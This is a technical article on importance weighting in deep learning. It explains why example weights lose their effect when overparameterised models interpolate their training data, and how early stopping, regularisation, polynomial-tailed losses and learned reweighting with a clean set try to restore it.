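# Learning Example Weights Jointly with the Model, and Whether It Cures the Overfitting of Importance Weighting

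## What is importance weighting, and in what ways can it overfit?

Importance weighting is a technique in statistics and machine learning that gives some training examples more influence than others, so that a model trained on one dataset does well on data with a different distribution. For instance, a driving dataset may contain thousands of ordinary cars for every ambulance, and a developer who needs the model to recognise both can make each ambulance count for more during training. The technique descends from importance sampling, which statisticians have used since the early 1950s to estimate averages over one distribution from samples of another. Importance weighting often stops working with large neural networks, and one proposed fix is to learn the weights while the model trains.

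Supervised learning trains a model on examples, each an input with a label. A loss is a number that measures how badly the model's prediction misses the label. Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss over the training examples, all counted equally. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM) because it uses the average over a finite ("empirical") sample to estimate the risk, which is the expected loss. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) justifies this by showing that a given model's average training loss is an unbiased estimate of its risk in use if the training examples come from the distribution on which people will use the model. The estimate is generally biased if they come from a different distribution.

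### Weighting by the density ratio

An example weight is a non-negative number that multiplies one training example's loss. The weighted risk is the sum of the training losses, each multiplied by its example weight, and ERM is the case in which all the weights are equal. An importance weight is one particular choice of example weight: the example's probability under the target distribution, divided by its probability under the training distribution. Write $p(z)$ for the training probability of an example $z$, $q(z)$ for its target probability and $\ell(z)$ for the loss of some fixed model. Then

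$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\,\ell(z)\right]=\sum_z p(z)\,\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\,\ell(z)$$

$$=\sum_z q(z)\,\ell(z)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\ell(z)\right].$$

The training probabilities cancel, so the weighted risk, divided by the number of examples, equals the target risk on average. The same holds for continuous data, with integrals in place of the sums.

The identity needs two conditions. First, the training distribution must give some probability to everything that can occur in the target, since no weight can make up for a kind of example that never appears. Second, the model must be fixed before anyone looks at the sample. Training breaks the second condition because it chooses the model for its low loss on the sample, so the model's weighted risk will usually underestimate its target risk. The underestimate is slight for a small model trained on plenty of data, but a model that can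 fit anything can have zero weighted risk even when its target risk is high.

Suppose a training set has 90 examples from group A and 10 from group B, and the target population is half A and half B. The importance weight is 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 for each A example and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for each B example. If a model fixed in advance gets 9 of the A examples and 4 of the B examples wrong, its unweighted error rate is 13%. Its weighted error count is 9 × 0.556 + 4 × 5 = 25, which is 25% of the 100 examples. A half-and-half population would give the same 25% if the model's error rates were 10% on A and 40% on B, as they are in the training set.

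The price is noise. Half of that 25% estimate rests on ten examples, and one more mistake in group B would move it by five points. The usual measure of the damage is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which here is 100² / (90 × 0.556² + 10 × 5²) = 10,000 / 277.8 = 36. Roughly, the weighted average is as noisy as a plain average over 36 examples taken directly from the target population. With a 99-to-1 split in place of 90-to-10, the figure drops to about 4.

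Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, relate this quantity to how well a trained model performs on the target distribution. They express it as a fraction of the sample (0.36 in the example) and adapt an earlier bound on the gap between target risk and weighted training risk. The bound grows as one over the square root of that fraction, so a fraction of 0.36 makes it about 1.67 times as large as it would be without shift. They also prove that adding features can never raise the large-sample value of the fraction, which is one reason density ratios behave badly on high-dimensional data. However, the bound also depends on the complexity of the model class, and it becomes too loose to be informative for models that can fit any labelling.

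A common compromise, which Kimura and Hino describe, raises each ratio to a power λ between 0 and 1. In the worked example it does this:

| λ | Weight in A | Weight in B | Group B's share of total weight | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ERM) | 1 | 1 | 10% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.745 | 2.236 | 25% | 80 |
| 1 (full correction) | 0.556 | 5 | 50% | 36 |

The intermediate row is still biased, because group B counts for too little, but it is much steadier. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best power depends on the severity of the shift, the tail of the ratio, the accuracy of the ratio's estimate, the noise, and the misfit of the model. Practitioners rarely know these beforehand, so they tune the power.

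### Shift, imbalance and wrong labels

Three uses of example weights recur in this literature. The one closest to the theory is correcting for distribution shift, where training and target data differ systematically. Under covariate shift, the frequency of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same, and the weight is a ratio of input probabilities. Under target shift (also "label shift"), the frequency of labels changes, and the weight is a ratio of label probabilities. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, concentrate on subpopulation shift, in which both distributions contain the same groups in different proportions, as in the example of A and B. In less simple cases, practitioners have to estimate the ratio from data, and Kimura and Hino note that the estimates become much worse when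 the two distributions are very different. Researchers are still developing the approach, and Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, estimate the ratios while training a deep network, for the general case in which inputs and labels shift together.

The example of the cars and the ambulances is a case of class imbalance. The standard remedy is to weight each example in inverse proportion to the frequency of its class. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains that, with unlimited data, this optimises balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on each class. Formally, the weighting corrects for target shift towards a population in which all classes are equally common.

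Importance weighting also applies to wrong labels, which are common in data from search engines or cheap crowdsourcing. The target here is the same population with correct labels. If a label is plainly wrong, the pair of input and label has probability zero under the target, so its importance weight is zero and it should not affect training. However, the formula does not help find such pairs.

### Should a high loss raise the weight or lower it?

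When nobody has marked the rare groups or the wrong labels, many methods compute each example's weight from its current training loss by a fixed rule. *Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) sorts these rules into two families that work in opposite directions. In the first, the weight rises with the loss. AdaBoost trains a series of classifiers, each with more weight on the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and focal loss shrinks the contribution of examples the model already classifies well. These rules suit imbalanced data, because a model learns rare classes late and their losses stay high. In the second family, the weight falls as the loss rises. Self-paced learning, for instance, begins with the easy examples and adds harder ones later. This suits data with wrong labels, because a label that contradicts the rest of the data produces a high loss.

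Suppose a half-trained model sees a photograph of an ambulance labelled "ambulance" and a photograph of a van mistakenly given the same label. If it gives "ambulance" a probability of 5% in both cases, the usual cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the label) is 3.0 for both. The first photograph should get a large weight and the second a weight of zero, but no function of the loss alone can assign both. To address this, Sugawara, Uchida and Shirakawa (2026), in *Neural Architecture Search of Sample Reweighting Networks for Complex Distribution Shift*, compute the weight from the classifier's internal features and the label instead of from the loss. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) notes that, even when wrong labels are the only defect, preferring low losses can favour easy examples over informative ones.

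Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) draw a stronger conclusion in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*. They argue that the problem has no definite answer unless someone specifies what unbiased data look like, because nothing in the training set distinguishes rare but correct examples from common errors. They therefore use a clean set (also called the validation, meta or reward set), a small collection of examples with trustworthy labels, in the proportions that matter for the model's eventual use. The clean set is too small to train a good model on, so they use it to judge the weights.

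Given a clean set, the weights can be learned. The best weights are those that give the trained model the lowest loss on the clean set. Finding them is a bilevel problem, one optimisation nested inside another, and solving it directly would require training a model to completion for every set of weights tried. Practical methods therefore alternate between updating the weights and updating the model in a single run. They typically raise the weight of a training example when a step that reduces its loss would also reduce the loss on the clean set. In *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization*, Ivanova and Ablin (2023) prove that the density ratio is a solution of an idealised version of the bilevel problem, with continuous distributions in place of finite samples. Learning the weights is thus a way to seek the importance weights, or something equally good for the clean loss,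 without estimating a ratio.

### Four failures under one name

Most of the overfitting in importance weighting starts with model size. An overparameterised model has enough parameters to fit every training example, including those with wrong labels, and in practice it usually has many more parameters than there are examples. It interpolates when it has fit them all and its training error is at or near zero. Deep networks routinely do this. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) gives their typical accuracy on training data as 95–100%, even on problems where accuracy on fresh data is only 50–80%.

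People who write about example weights use "overfitting" for at least four things that happen to such models, and the cures differ.

Weighting loses its effect when weighted and unweighted training converge to the same model. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) contrasts this with the classical case of fitting a straight line to curved data, where some error is unavoidable and the weights determine where it falls. An interpolating network can fit every training example. If its loss is zero on all 100 examples of groups A and B, the weighted risk is zero under weights of 0.556 and 5, equal weights, or any others. The weights then give no reason to prefer one interpolating model to another, even if the models make very different predictions for new members of group B. Byrd and Lipton observed that the effect of class weights fades over long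 training. Zhai and colleagues proved a version of this result that covers weights that change during training, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis find that the benefit of weighting comes early in training.

Label memorisation is the fitting of wrong training labels, at the expense of test accuracy. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced all the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. An Inception network with about 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but only 9.78% on test images, which is chance. When they corrupted only some of the labels, the networks again fitted everything, and test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks from different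 starting points on the same random labels. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on unseen images they disagreed more as each grew more confident. What a network learns from purely random labels therefore depends heavily on its starting point and is not a reliable guide to new images. If the model goes on to interpolate, a small weight on a wrong label only slows the fitting, whereas a weight of exactly zero removes the example from the loss.

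Weight concentration is the collapse of nearly all the weight onto a few training examples. Ivanova and Ablin found that when the weights and model are learned together, the run can end with only a handful of non-zero weights, so the model has in effect trained on only those examples. If five of 1,000 examples end up with equal weight and the rest with none, the effective sample size is five. Extreme density ratios do similar damage even when the weights aren't learned, as the 99-to-1 split showed.

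The last of the four is that the learned weights can themselves overfit the clean set. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*, took 2,000 training images of handwritten digits, gave each a wrong label with probability one half, and learned one weight per image against 200 clean images. With enough optimisation steps, the loss on the clean images kept falling while the loss on test images rose. There were ten weights for every clean image, so this result is not very surprising. *On Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Optimization Problem* (2022) also reports rising test loss on a similar task with 1,000 clean images. *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning* (2024) reports an extreme case of the same mechanism without example weights. Tuning more than 50 million regularisation settings against 50 validation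 images produced perfect validation accuracy and much lower test accuracy.

A remedy for the overfitting of importance weighting must fix the loss of weighting effect, because that failure makes even correct weights useless. If the data contain wrong labels, it must also prevent label memorisation. Success on noisy data is only limited evidence that the weighting effect has been restored, because a method can beat ERM there merely by pushing the bad examples to zero weight, without its weights having any lasting influence on how the model treats the good ones. Learning the weights can also cause weight concentration and makes overfitting to the clean set possible, so the remedy must keep both small enough that the model still gains on the target data.

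## Why do example weights lose their effect in a model that fits all its training data?

Byrd and Lipton tested the effect of example weights mainly on photographs of cats and dogs. They trained convolutional networks, a standard design for images, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each animal. They used 17 weight ratios between the classes, from 256:1 to 1:256 in powers of two, and set each ratio by scaling down the loss on one class. For each ratio, they trained nine networks from different random starting points for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and recorded the share of new images that each network classified as dogs.

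Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of images that the networks classified as dogs. The effect then faded, and after 1,000 epochs the weight ratio had no clear relation to that share. This was true for test images of cats and dogs, images from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, and random noise. The shares began to converge only long after the networks had reached perfect training accuracy, and networks with the most extreme weights took the longest.

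Two networks can label the same number of images as dogs and still disagree about which ones. To check, Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote among the nine networks in each setting and compared the votes across settings. For a typical test image, 82% of the 17 votes agreed. Within a single setting, 78% of the nine networks agreed. This comparison makes the evidence for their conclusion look somewhat stronger than it is, because a majority vote averages away random differences that remain in the 78% figure. Still, most of the labels stayed the same when the weight ratio changed by a factor of 65,536.

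When every photograph clearly shows a cat or a dog, the ideal classifier is the same under all 17 settings, which could explain why the weights had so little effect. Byrd and Lipton therefore flipped the labels of 5% of the training images in each class. A cat photograph then had a 5% chance of being labelled "dog", so at any ratio above 19:1 in favour of dogs, calling every image a dog minimises the expected weighted loss. The networks instead fitted the flipped labels along with the rest, and the weights again had little influence on the final shares.

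The effect of the weights also faded with cars and trucks, with the Adam optimiser in place of plain stochastic gradient descent, and with BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases. Under the more extreme weights, BERT needed over 100 epochs to settle. People usually fine-tune it for three or four, and the weights would still have an effect at that point.

Three common additions to training behaved differently from one another:

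| Addition | What it does | Effect of the weights after long training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2 regularisation | Penalises large parameters | Partly restored |
| Dropout | Switches off a random half of the hidden units at each step | Still absent |
| Batch normalisation | Rescales the signals inside the network, batch by batch | Present in a residual network, and gone when they removed the normalisation |

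Byrd and Lipton had expected L2 regularisation and dropout to differ because, according to the theory below, only L2 regularisation stops the parameters from growing without limit. They had no firm explanation for the batch normalisation result. They also found that deleting training examples from one class shifted predictions towards the other class, and that weighting the loss to compensate did not shift them back.

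### Two training examples and three parameters

Linear regression with more parameters than examples shows why the weights lose their effect. Suppose the model predicts $\theta\cdot x$, its loss is half the squared error, and its two training examples are $x_1=(1,0,1)$ with label 1 and $x_2=(0,1,1)$ with label −1. Every parameter vector of the form $(1-s,\,-1-s,\,s)$, where $s$ is any number, fits both examples exactly. These vectors give different predictions on new inputs. For example, the prediction for $(0,0,1)$ is $s$.

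Gradient descent with example weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and learning rate $\eta$ makes the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\sum_{i} w_i\,(\theta\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i .$$

Every update is therefore a multiple of $x_1$ plus a multiple of $x_2$. If training starts from zero, the parameters always have the form $a x_1+b x_2=(a,\,b,\,a+b)$. Fitting both labels requires $2a+b=1$ and $a+2b=-1$, whose only solution is $a=1$, $b=-1$. Any pair of positive weights leads to $\theta=(1,-1,0)$, because the weights change how far each step goes along $x_1$ and $x_2$ but can't produce a step in any other direction.

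This is an instance of implicit bias, because the algorithm always ends at $s=0$ even though it was given no explicit preference for it. The resulting vector, $(1,-1,0)$, is also the shortest one that fits the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes this preference for the minimum norm as the rule for linear regression.

The weights do change the route and the speed. Let $r_i=\theta\cdot x_i-y_i$ be the error on example $i$, and measure time as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. For small steps,

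$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_1&0\\0&w_2\end{pmatrix}r .$$

With both weights equal to 1, the errors shrink with a time constant of 1 unit. With weights of 1 and 0.01, the matrix product has eigenvalues of about 2.005 and 0.015, so two combinations of the errors shrink with time constants of about 0.5 and 67 units, respectively.

| Time | $\theta$ with weights 1 and 1 | $\theta$ with weights 1 and 0.01 | Weighted model's prediction for $x_2$ (label −1) |
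| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | (0.99, −0.99, 0.00) | (0.53, −0.07, 0.46) | 0.39 |
| 50 | (1.00, −1.00, 0.00) | (0.76, −0.53, 0.24) | −0.29 |
| 300 | (1.00, −1.00, 0.00) | (0.99, −0.99, 0.01) | −0.98 |

At time 5 the unweighted model has almost finished fitting the training data. The weighted model has fitted $x_1$ but still gets the sign of $x_2$ wrong. For the new input (0,0,1), it predicts 0.46, while the unweighted model predicts zero. Stopping training at this point gives a model that reflects the weights, but by time 300 the two models hardly differ.

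### Weights that change during training

The argument about directions doesn't require the weights to be constant. Zhai and colleagues extend it to what they call generalised reweighting, which covers any method that gives example $i$ a weight $q_i^{(t)}$ at step $t$ and then takes a step on the weighted loss. This includes fixed importance weights and Group DRO, which keeps raising the weights of the groups with the highest loss. They prove that if the training inputs are linearly independent and the training error goes to zero, a linear model with squared loss converges to a solution that depends only on the inputs, the labels and the starting point, and that ERM reaches the same solution from the same start.

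Zhai and colleagues prove that the training error goes to zero, for a small enough learning rate, if every example's weight converges to a strictly positive limit. An example whose weight reaches zero may never get fitted, and then the earlier argument no longer determines where the model ends up.

A small experiment illustrates the result with a linear model of 784 parameters and six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, importance weighting and Group DRO all ended at the same parameter vector. Group DRO's weights changed at first, then settled at positive values, as the theorem requires.

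For neural networks the argument needs an approximation. If a network is very wide, meaning that each hidden layer has a great many units, its parameters barely have to move to fit the training data. A first-order expansion around the starting point $\theta^{(0)}$ then describes it well throughout training:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta^{(0)})+(\theta-\theta^{(0)})\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta^{(0)}).$$

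The right-hand side is linear in the parameters, with the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta^{(0)})$ in place of the input, so the argument from the two-point example applies again. It is harder to show that the approximation stays good while the weights keep changing. Zhai and colleagues prove this for fully connected networks with squared loss, under the same condition on the limits of the weights. On any test input of length at most 1, the eventual gap between the reweighted network and the ERM network is, with high probability, at most of order $d^{-1/4}$ for width $d$, so multiplying the width by 16 halves the bound.

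Critics of this kind of theory usually object that real networks don't behave like their linear expansions. Real networks learn new internal features as they train, but in the wide limit the features stay practically frozen, which critics call lazy training. Zhai and colleagues accept the point but reply that the wide limit has still taught researchers a good deal about networks that are otherwise too hard to analyse. The experiments with cats and dogs are probably a better reply, because the effect of the weights faded as predicted in networks of ordinary width. But it did not fade within 1,000 epochs in the residual network with batch normalisation, which the wide-network theorem does not include. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect fading but does not guarantee it for a particular architecture.

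### Classification and the maximum margin

Most classifiers minimize cross-entropy instead of squared error. For two classes with labels $y=\pm1$, let $m=y\,(\theta\cdot x)$ be the margin, the score that the model gives to the correct label. The cross-entropy loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, falls towards zero as the margin grows but never reaches it. On separable data (data that some linear classifier gets entirely right), gradient descent can therefore always lower the loss further by enlarging $\theta$. The length of $\theta$ goes to infinity while its direction converges, and only the direction determines which label the model chooses.

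The direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, the parameter vector of length 1 whose smallest margin is largest. Its boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* states the theorem for every loss with an exponential tail, including cross-entropy. In the two-point example, this classifier again points along $(1,-1,0)$.

In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) give an argument for why the weights lose their effect. If the weights are whole numbers, giving an example a weight of 5 is the same as putting five copies of it in the training set. Copies don't move the examples nearest the maximum-margin boundary, so the boundary stays where it was.

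The exponential tail accounts for how the effect fades. For large margins the weighted loss is approximately

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)},$$

so a weight of $w$ amounts to shifting the margin by the fixed quantity $\ln w$. A weight of 256 shifts it by only 5.5. Since all the margins go to infinity, a fixed shift between them eventually makes no difference to the direction.

In the two-point example with an exponential loss and weights of 1 and 0.01, the margins after a long time $t$ are close to $\ln t$ and $\ln t-4.6$. The down-weighted example's margin is 67% of the other's at $t$ = one million and 83% at $t$ = one trillion. The ratio approaches 1, its value at the maximum-margin solution, but very slowly.

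Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove the general version for fixed weights. Let the weights lie between $1/M$ and $M$ before they are rescaled to sum to 1, and let $\theta^*$ be the maximum-margin direction, $\gamma^*$ its margin and $n$ the number of examples. Then, up to a constant factor,

$$\left\|\frac{\theta^{(t)}}{\|\theta^{(t)}\|}-\theta^*\right\|\;\lesssim\;\frac{\log n+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,w)+M}{\gamma^*\,\log t}.$$

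The weights appear only in the numerator, so they change neither the limit $\theta^*$ nor the $1/\log t$ rate. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the weights are from $p^*$, a set of proportions that expresses $\theta^*$ as a weighted sum of the training examples. These proportions put their mass on the examples nearest to the boundary, so weighting those examples more heavily can bring the model to the maximum-margin solution sooner. Correcting a distribution shift is a different goal and can conflict with this one, because the examples nearest to the boundary may not be the ones that the target distribution contains more of.

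If the data are not separable, the weights permanently affect the model. Xu and colleagues split such a dataset into a largest separable part and a remainder, and show that the weights determine where the model settles on the remainder. This is the classical case, as when a straight line is fitted to curved data. Flexible models can still need weighting. Kimura and Hino cite a 2023 result by Gogolashvili and colleagues that importance weighting remains necessary for non-parametric models that are misspecified, meaning that they cannot represent the true relationship.

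The evidence for nonlinear networks is a little weaker. *Position* (2026) summarises work by Lyu and Li on homogeneous networks, whose output scales by a fixed power when all the parameters are multiplied by a constant. After training error reaches zero, the margin divided by the appropriate power of the parameters' length keeps growing, which Lyu and Li observed on standard image datasets. Xu and colleagues add example weights and a vanishingly small penalty on the parameters, and prove that the best solution attains the maximum margin whatever the weights. This rules out an effect of the weights on the margin, but different networks can have the same margin, so the weights could still affect which maximum-margin network training finds.

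Zhai and colleagues extend the linear case to changing weights. With cross-entropy, if the weights converge to positive limits, the direction again converges to the maximum-margin classifier. A weaker condition, that no weight approaches zero, is enough if we also assume that the training error vanishes and the direction converges. They could not extend this result to wide networks trained without a penalty on the parameters, because the parameters go to infinity and leave the region where the linear expansion is accurate. Their theorem for these networks therefore covers only squared loss, although most practitioners use cross-entropy.

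A more recent result allows the weights to keep changing throughout training. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, study Adam when it processes one example at a time. On datasets where all the coordinates of an example have the same absolute size, each pass through the data approximates a step of gradient descent with example weights that vary between two positive bounds. They prove that under these conditions the direction of the parameter vector still converges to the ordinary maximum-margin classifier, provided that the loss goes to zero and the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule. Adam on the full dataset converges to a different classifier, which maximises the margin relative to the largest single parameter instead of the vector's overall length. The choice of optimiser and batch size can therefore change the final model in a setting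 where bounded positive weights do not.

### Stopping early, or penalising the parameters

All of these theorems describe the limit of infinite training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis object that even a linear model approaches the maximum-margin solution exponentially slowly, so the limit may be a poor guide to a network trained for a realistic time. The two-point example supports their objection, since the weights still have a clear effect at $t$ = one million. In the cats-and-dogs experiments, however, weighted networks had become hard to tell apart after 1,000 epochs. Perhaps the predicted labels of test images settle well before the direction of the parameters does, since only images close to the boundary can change sides.

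To see what the weights do in the meantime, Zhao and Thrampoulidis analyse a toy model in which two freely trainable matrices replace the network and squared loss replaces cross-entropy. Half of the classes are common, with $R$ times as many examples each as the rare ones. The model has to learn to tell the common classes apart, to separate common from rare, and to tell the rare classes apart. Under ERM it learns these in that order, and the last takes $\sqrt R$ times as long as the first. With weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency, the corresponding ratio is

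$$\frac{\sqrt2\,\sqrt{R+1}}{\sqrt R+1},$$

which never exceeds $\sqrt2$. For $R=10$ the ratios are 3.2 and 1.13. Both versions end at the same predictions.

A real network followed the same pattern. On four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 training images and two with 10, ERM separated the common classes by step 40 and the rare ones only at step 183. With weights, the network had improved on all four classes together by step 70. The analysis covers how fast a model fits its training data and leaves accuracy on new data to future work.

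Xu and colleagues bound the error under the target distribution by the sum of two terms, for any chosen margin threshold. The first is the share of training examples whose margin falls below the threshold, with each example counted according to its density ratio. The second grows with the difference between the training and target distributions and shrinks as the threshold rises. Before the model separates all the training data, weights that follow the density ratio can reduce the first term by raising the margins of the examples that count most. Once the model has separated the data, the threshold can be set at its smallest margin, so the first term vanishes and the weights affect the bound only through the size of that margin.

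L2 regularisation keeps the parameters finite, so in principle the weights have a permanent effect. In the two-point example, add a penalty of $\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the weighted loss and keep the weights at 1 and 0.01. With $\mu=0.0001$ the model ends at (1.00, −0.99, 0.00), which is almost the unweighted solution. With $\mu=0.1$ it ends at (0.54, −0.13, 0.41), and the weights have a large effect. But this model predicts 0.28 for $x_2$, whose label is −1, so it no longer fits its training data.

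Zhai and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general for wide networks with squared loss. If the penalised, reweighted network has a training error below $\varepsilon$, its predictions come within order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of those of unpenalised ERM as the width grows. A penalty must therefore noticeably raise the training error before the weights can make a substantial difference. For cross-entropy, they prove that a penalised network with very low training error gives the same label as the maximum-margin solution of its linear expansion to every test input that is not too close to the boundary.

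This makes the partial success of L2 regularisation in the cats-and-dogs experiments less reassuring. Byrd and Lipton objected that the strength of the weighting then depends on the strength of the penalty, which is unrelated to the distribution shift and which there is no principled way to choose. The same objection applies to the stopping time, because the density ratio determines what the weights should be but not the epoch at which they will have had the right amount of effect on the network.

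Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping lets reweighting methods beat ERM on some easy tasks, but they cite two large benchmark comparisons in which the methods brought no significant gain on realistic problems, even with early stopping. The comparisons measured how well the methods perform, so they do not contradict the finding that the weights still affect the model when training stops early.

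### Changing the loss

Wang and colleagues argue that the exponential tail is to blame for the fading, and that having too many parameters is not enough to cause it. They replace the tail with one that falls off as a power of the margin, such as $1/m^\alpha$. Linear models still fit all the training data and their parameters still grow without limit, but the direction now converges to the unit vector that minimises

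$$\sum_i \frac{w_i}{m_i^{\alpha}}$$

among those that classify every example correctly. The weights remain in the formula. With this tail, multiplying the loss by $w$ has the same effect as dividing the margin by $w^{1/\alpha}$, and a change of scale does not become negligible as margins grow, whereas a fixed shift does. In the two-point example with $\alpha=1$ and weights of 1 and 0.01, the parameters converge to the direction (0.71, −0.42, 0.29), and the down-weighted example keeps only 13% of the other's margin however long training lasts.

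However, the importance weight is no longer the best choice. Wang and colleagues analyse two classes in very high dimension, where the common class has $\tau$ times as many training examples and the test set is balanced. For $\alpha=1$, they prove that the test error is low when each rare example has a weight of about $\tau^3$, rather than the density ratio, $\tau$. At ten to one, that means a weight of about 1,000 instead of 10. The rare class needs this much weight because an example's effect on the classifier grows only as the cube root of its weight. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier has a test error of at least 1/8 once the imbalance is severe enough.

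They then trained networks on two image tasks. The first used images of cats and dogs at a ratio of ten to one. The second used a small subset of CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with hair colour as the label and very unequal numbers of the four combinations of hair colour and sex. Both test sets were balanced. "Sharpened" weights are importance weights raised to the power 1.5 for the animals and 2 for the portraits.

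| Training | Animals, cross-entropy | Animals, polynomial tail | Portraits, cross-entropy | Portraits, polynomial tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No weights, to interpolation | 60.5% | 56.4% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| Importance weights, to interpolation | 57.8% | 60.4% | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| Sharpened weights, to interpolation | 57.4% | 63.0% | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| Importance weights, stopped early | 62.5% | 63.4% | 84.9% | 84.0% |
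| Sharpened weights, stopped early | 61.2% | 63.5% | 85.1% | 85.9% |

With the polynomial-tailed loss, weights raise the accuracy of interpolating networks on both tasks, and sharper weights raise it further. With cross-entropy, weights bring no gain. They seem to lower accuracy on the animals, from 60.5% to 57.8%, though Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to variation between runs. The new loss therefore restores the effect of the weights, but the gain in accuracy is less impressive. On the portraits, plain cross-entropy with importance weights and early stopping beats every interpolating network tested, and on the animals it comes within half a point of the best one. The experiment has no early-stopped networks without weights, so we can't tell how much of the benefit of early stopping came from the weights.

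Results for the worst-off group show the same pattern. After tuning, the polynomial loss reached 53.3% accuracy on the portrait group where it did worst, compared with 43.1% for weighted cross-entropy. Discarding examples from the larger groups until all four were the same size, then training with ordinary cross-entropy, gave 72.1%, though with a standard error of 8.6 points.

Other losses change the limit without using example weights. Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, explain why the maximum-margin classifier does badly on rare classes. In their model, the classifier for each class is a sum of training examples from all classes, and for a rare class the random noise in the many common examples overwhelms the signal in the few rare ones. Margin adjustment divides the differences between class scores by a number $\delta_y$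 that is larger for rare classes, so the limiting classifier must give rare examples a proportionally larger margin. Adding a constant to each class's score during training does not change the limit, because under an exponential tail it amounts to a fixed shift, as example weights do. Subtracting the constants after training does help, because the parameters can no longer grow enough to make them negligible. Mor and Carmon find no method that is best in every case.

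For weights learned during training, the polynomial tail has one advantage over these alternatives, which is that the weights keep affecting the solution. According to Zhai and colleagues, their convergence theorem extends the result on polynomial tails to changing weights that approach positive limits. A linear classifier trained this way converges to a solution that depends on those limits, so the final weights would still matter after the model has fitted all its training data.

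## How does learning to reweight compute a weight from a clean set?

Learning to reweight, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2018, approximates a solution to the bilevel problem with little compute. It calculates a new weight for a training example each time the example appears in training.

### The bilevel problem

Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on training example $i$, and let $C(\theta)$ be its average loss on the clean set. The inner problem is to train the model with a given set of weights on the $N$ training examples:

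$$\theta^*(w)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

The outer problem is to choose the weights whose trained model does best on the clean set:

$$w^*=\arg\min_{w\ge 0}\,C\big(\theta^*(w)\big).$$

The weights affect the clean-set loss only through the model trained with them. They can't be negative, because a negative weight would train the model to increase its loss on that example, which Ren and colleagues warn usually makes training unstable.

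Ivanova and Ablin prove that the density ratio solves this problem. They assume unlimited data from both distributions, a training distribution that covers the target, and the same loss at both levels. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the parameters with the lowest target risk, so that no choice of weights can lead to a better model. If each weight equals the density ratio, the weighted training loss is identical to the target risk, so training leads to $\tilde\theta$.

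However, the density ratio may be only one of many solutions, and an overparameterised model can have a great many. In the two-point example of the previous section, every pair of positive weights led to the same parameters, $(1,-1,0)$, and therefore to the same clean-set loss after training. The outer objective is then no lower for the density ratio than for equal weights. Ivanova and Ablin avoid this by assuming that each training loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at no less than some fixed rate in every direction. Adding an L2 penalty to a convex loss makes it strongly convex. Each set of weights then has exactly one best model, but the assumption excludes the unpenalised interpolating networks in which weights lose their effect.

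### The exact hypergradient

An obvious way to solve the outer problem is gradient descent on the weights. This needs the hypergradient, the gradient of the clean-set loss with respect to the example weights. (The term also covers gradients with respect to other settings of the training procedure, such as the learning rate.)

At the trained parameters $\theta^*$, the weighted training gradients sum to zero. If $w_i$ rises slightly, $\theta^*$ has to move so that they still do. Differentiating this condition gives

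$$\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial w_i}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\theta^*),\qquad H=\sum_k w_k\nabla^2\ell_k(\theta^*),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. By the chain rule, the hypergradient is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial w_i}=-\nabla C(\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta^*).$$

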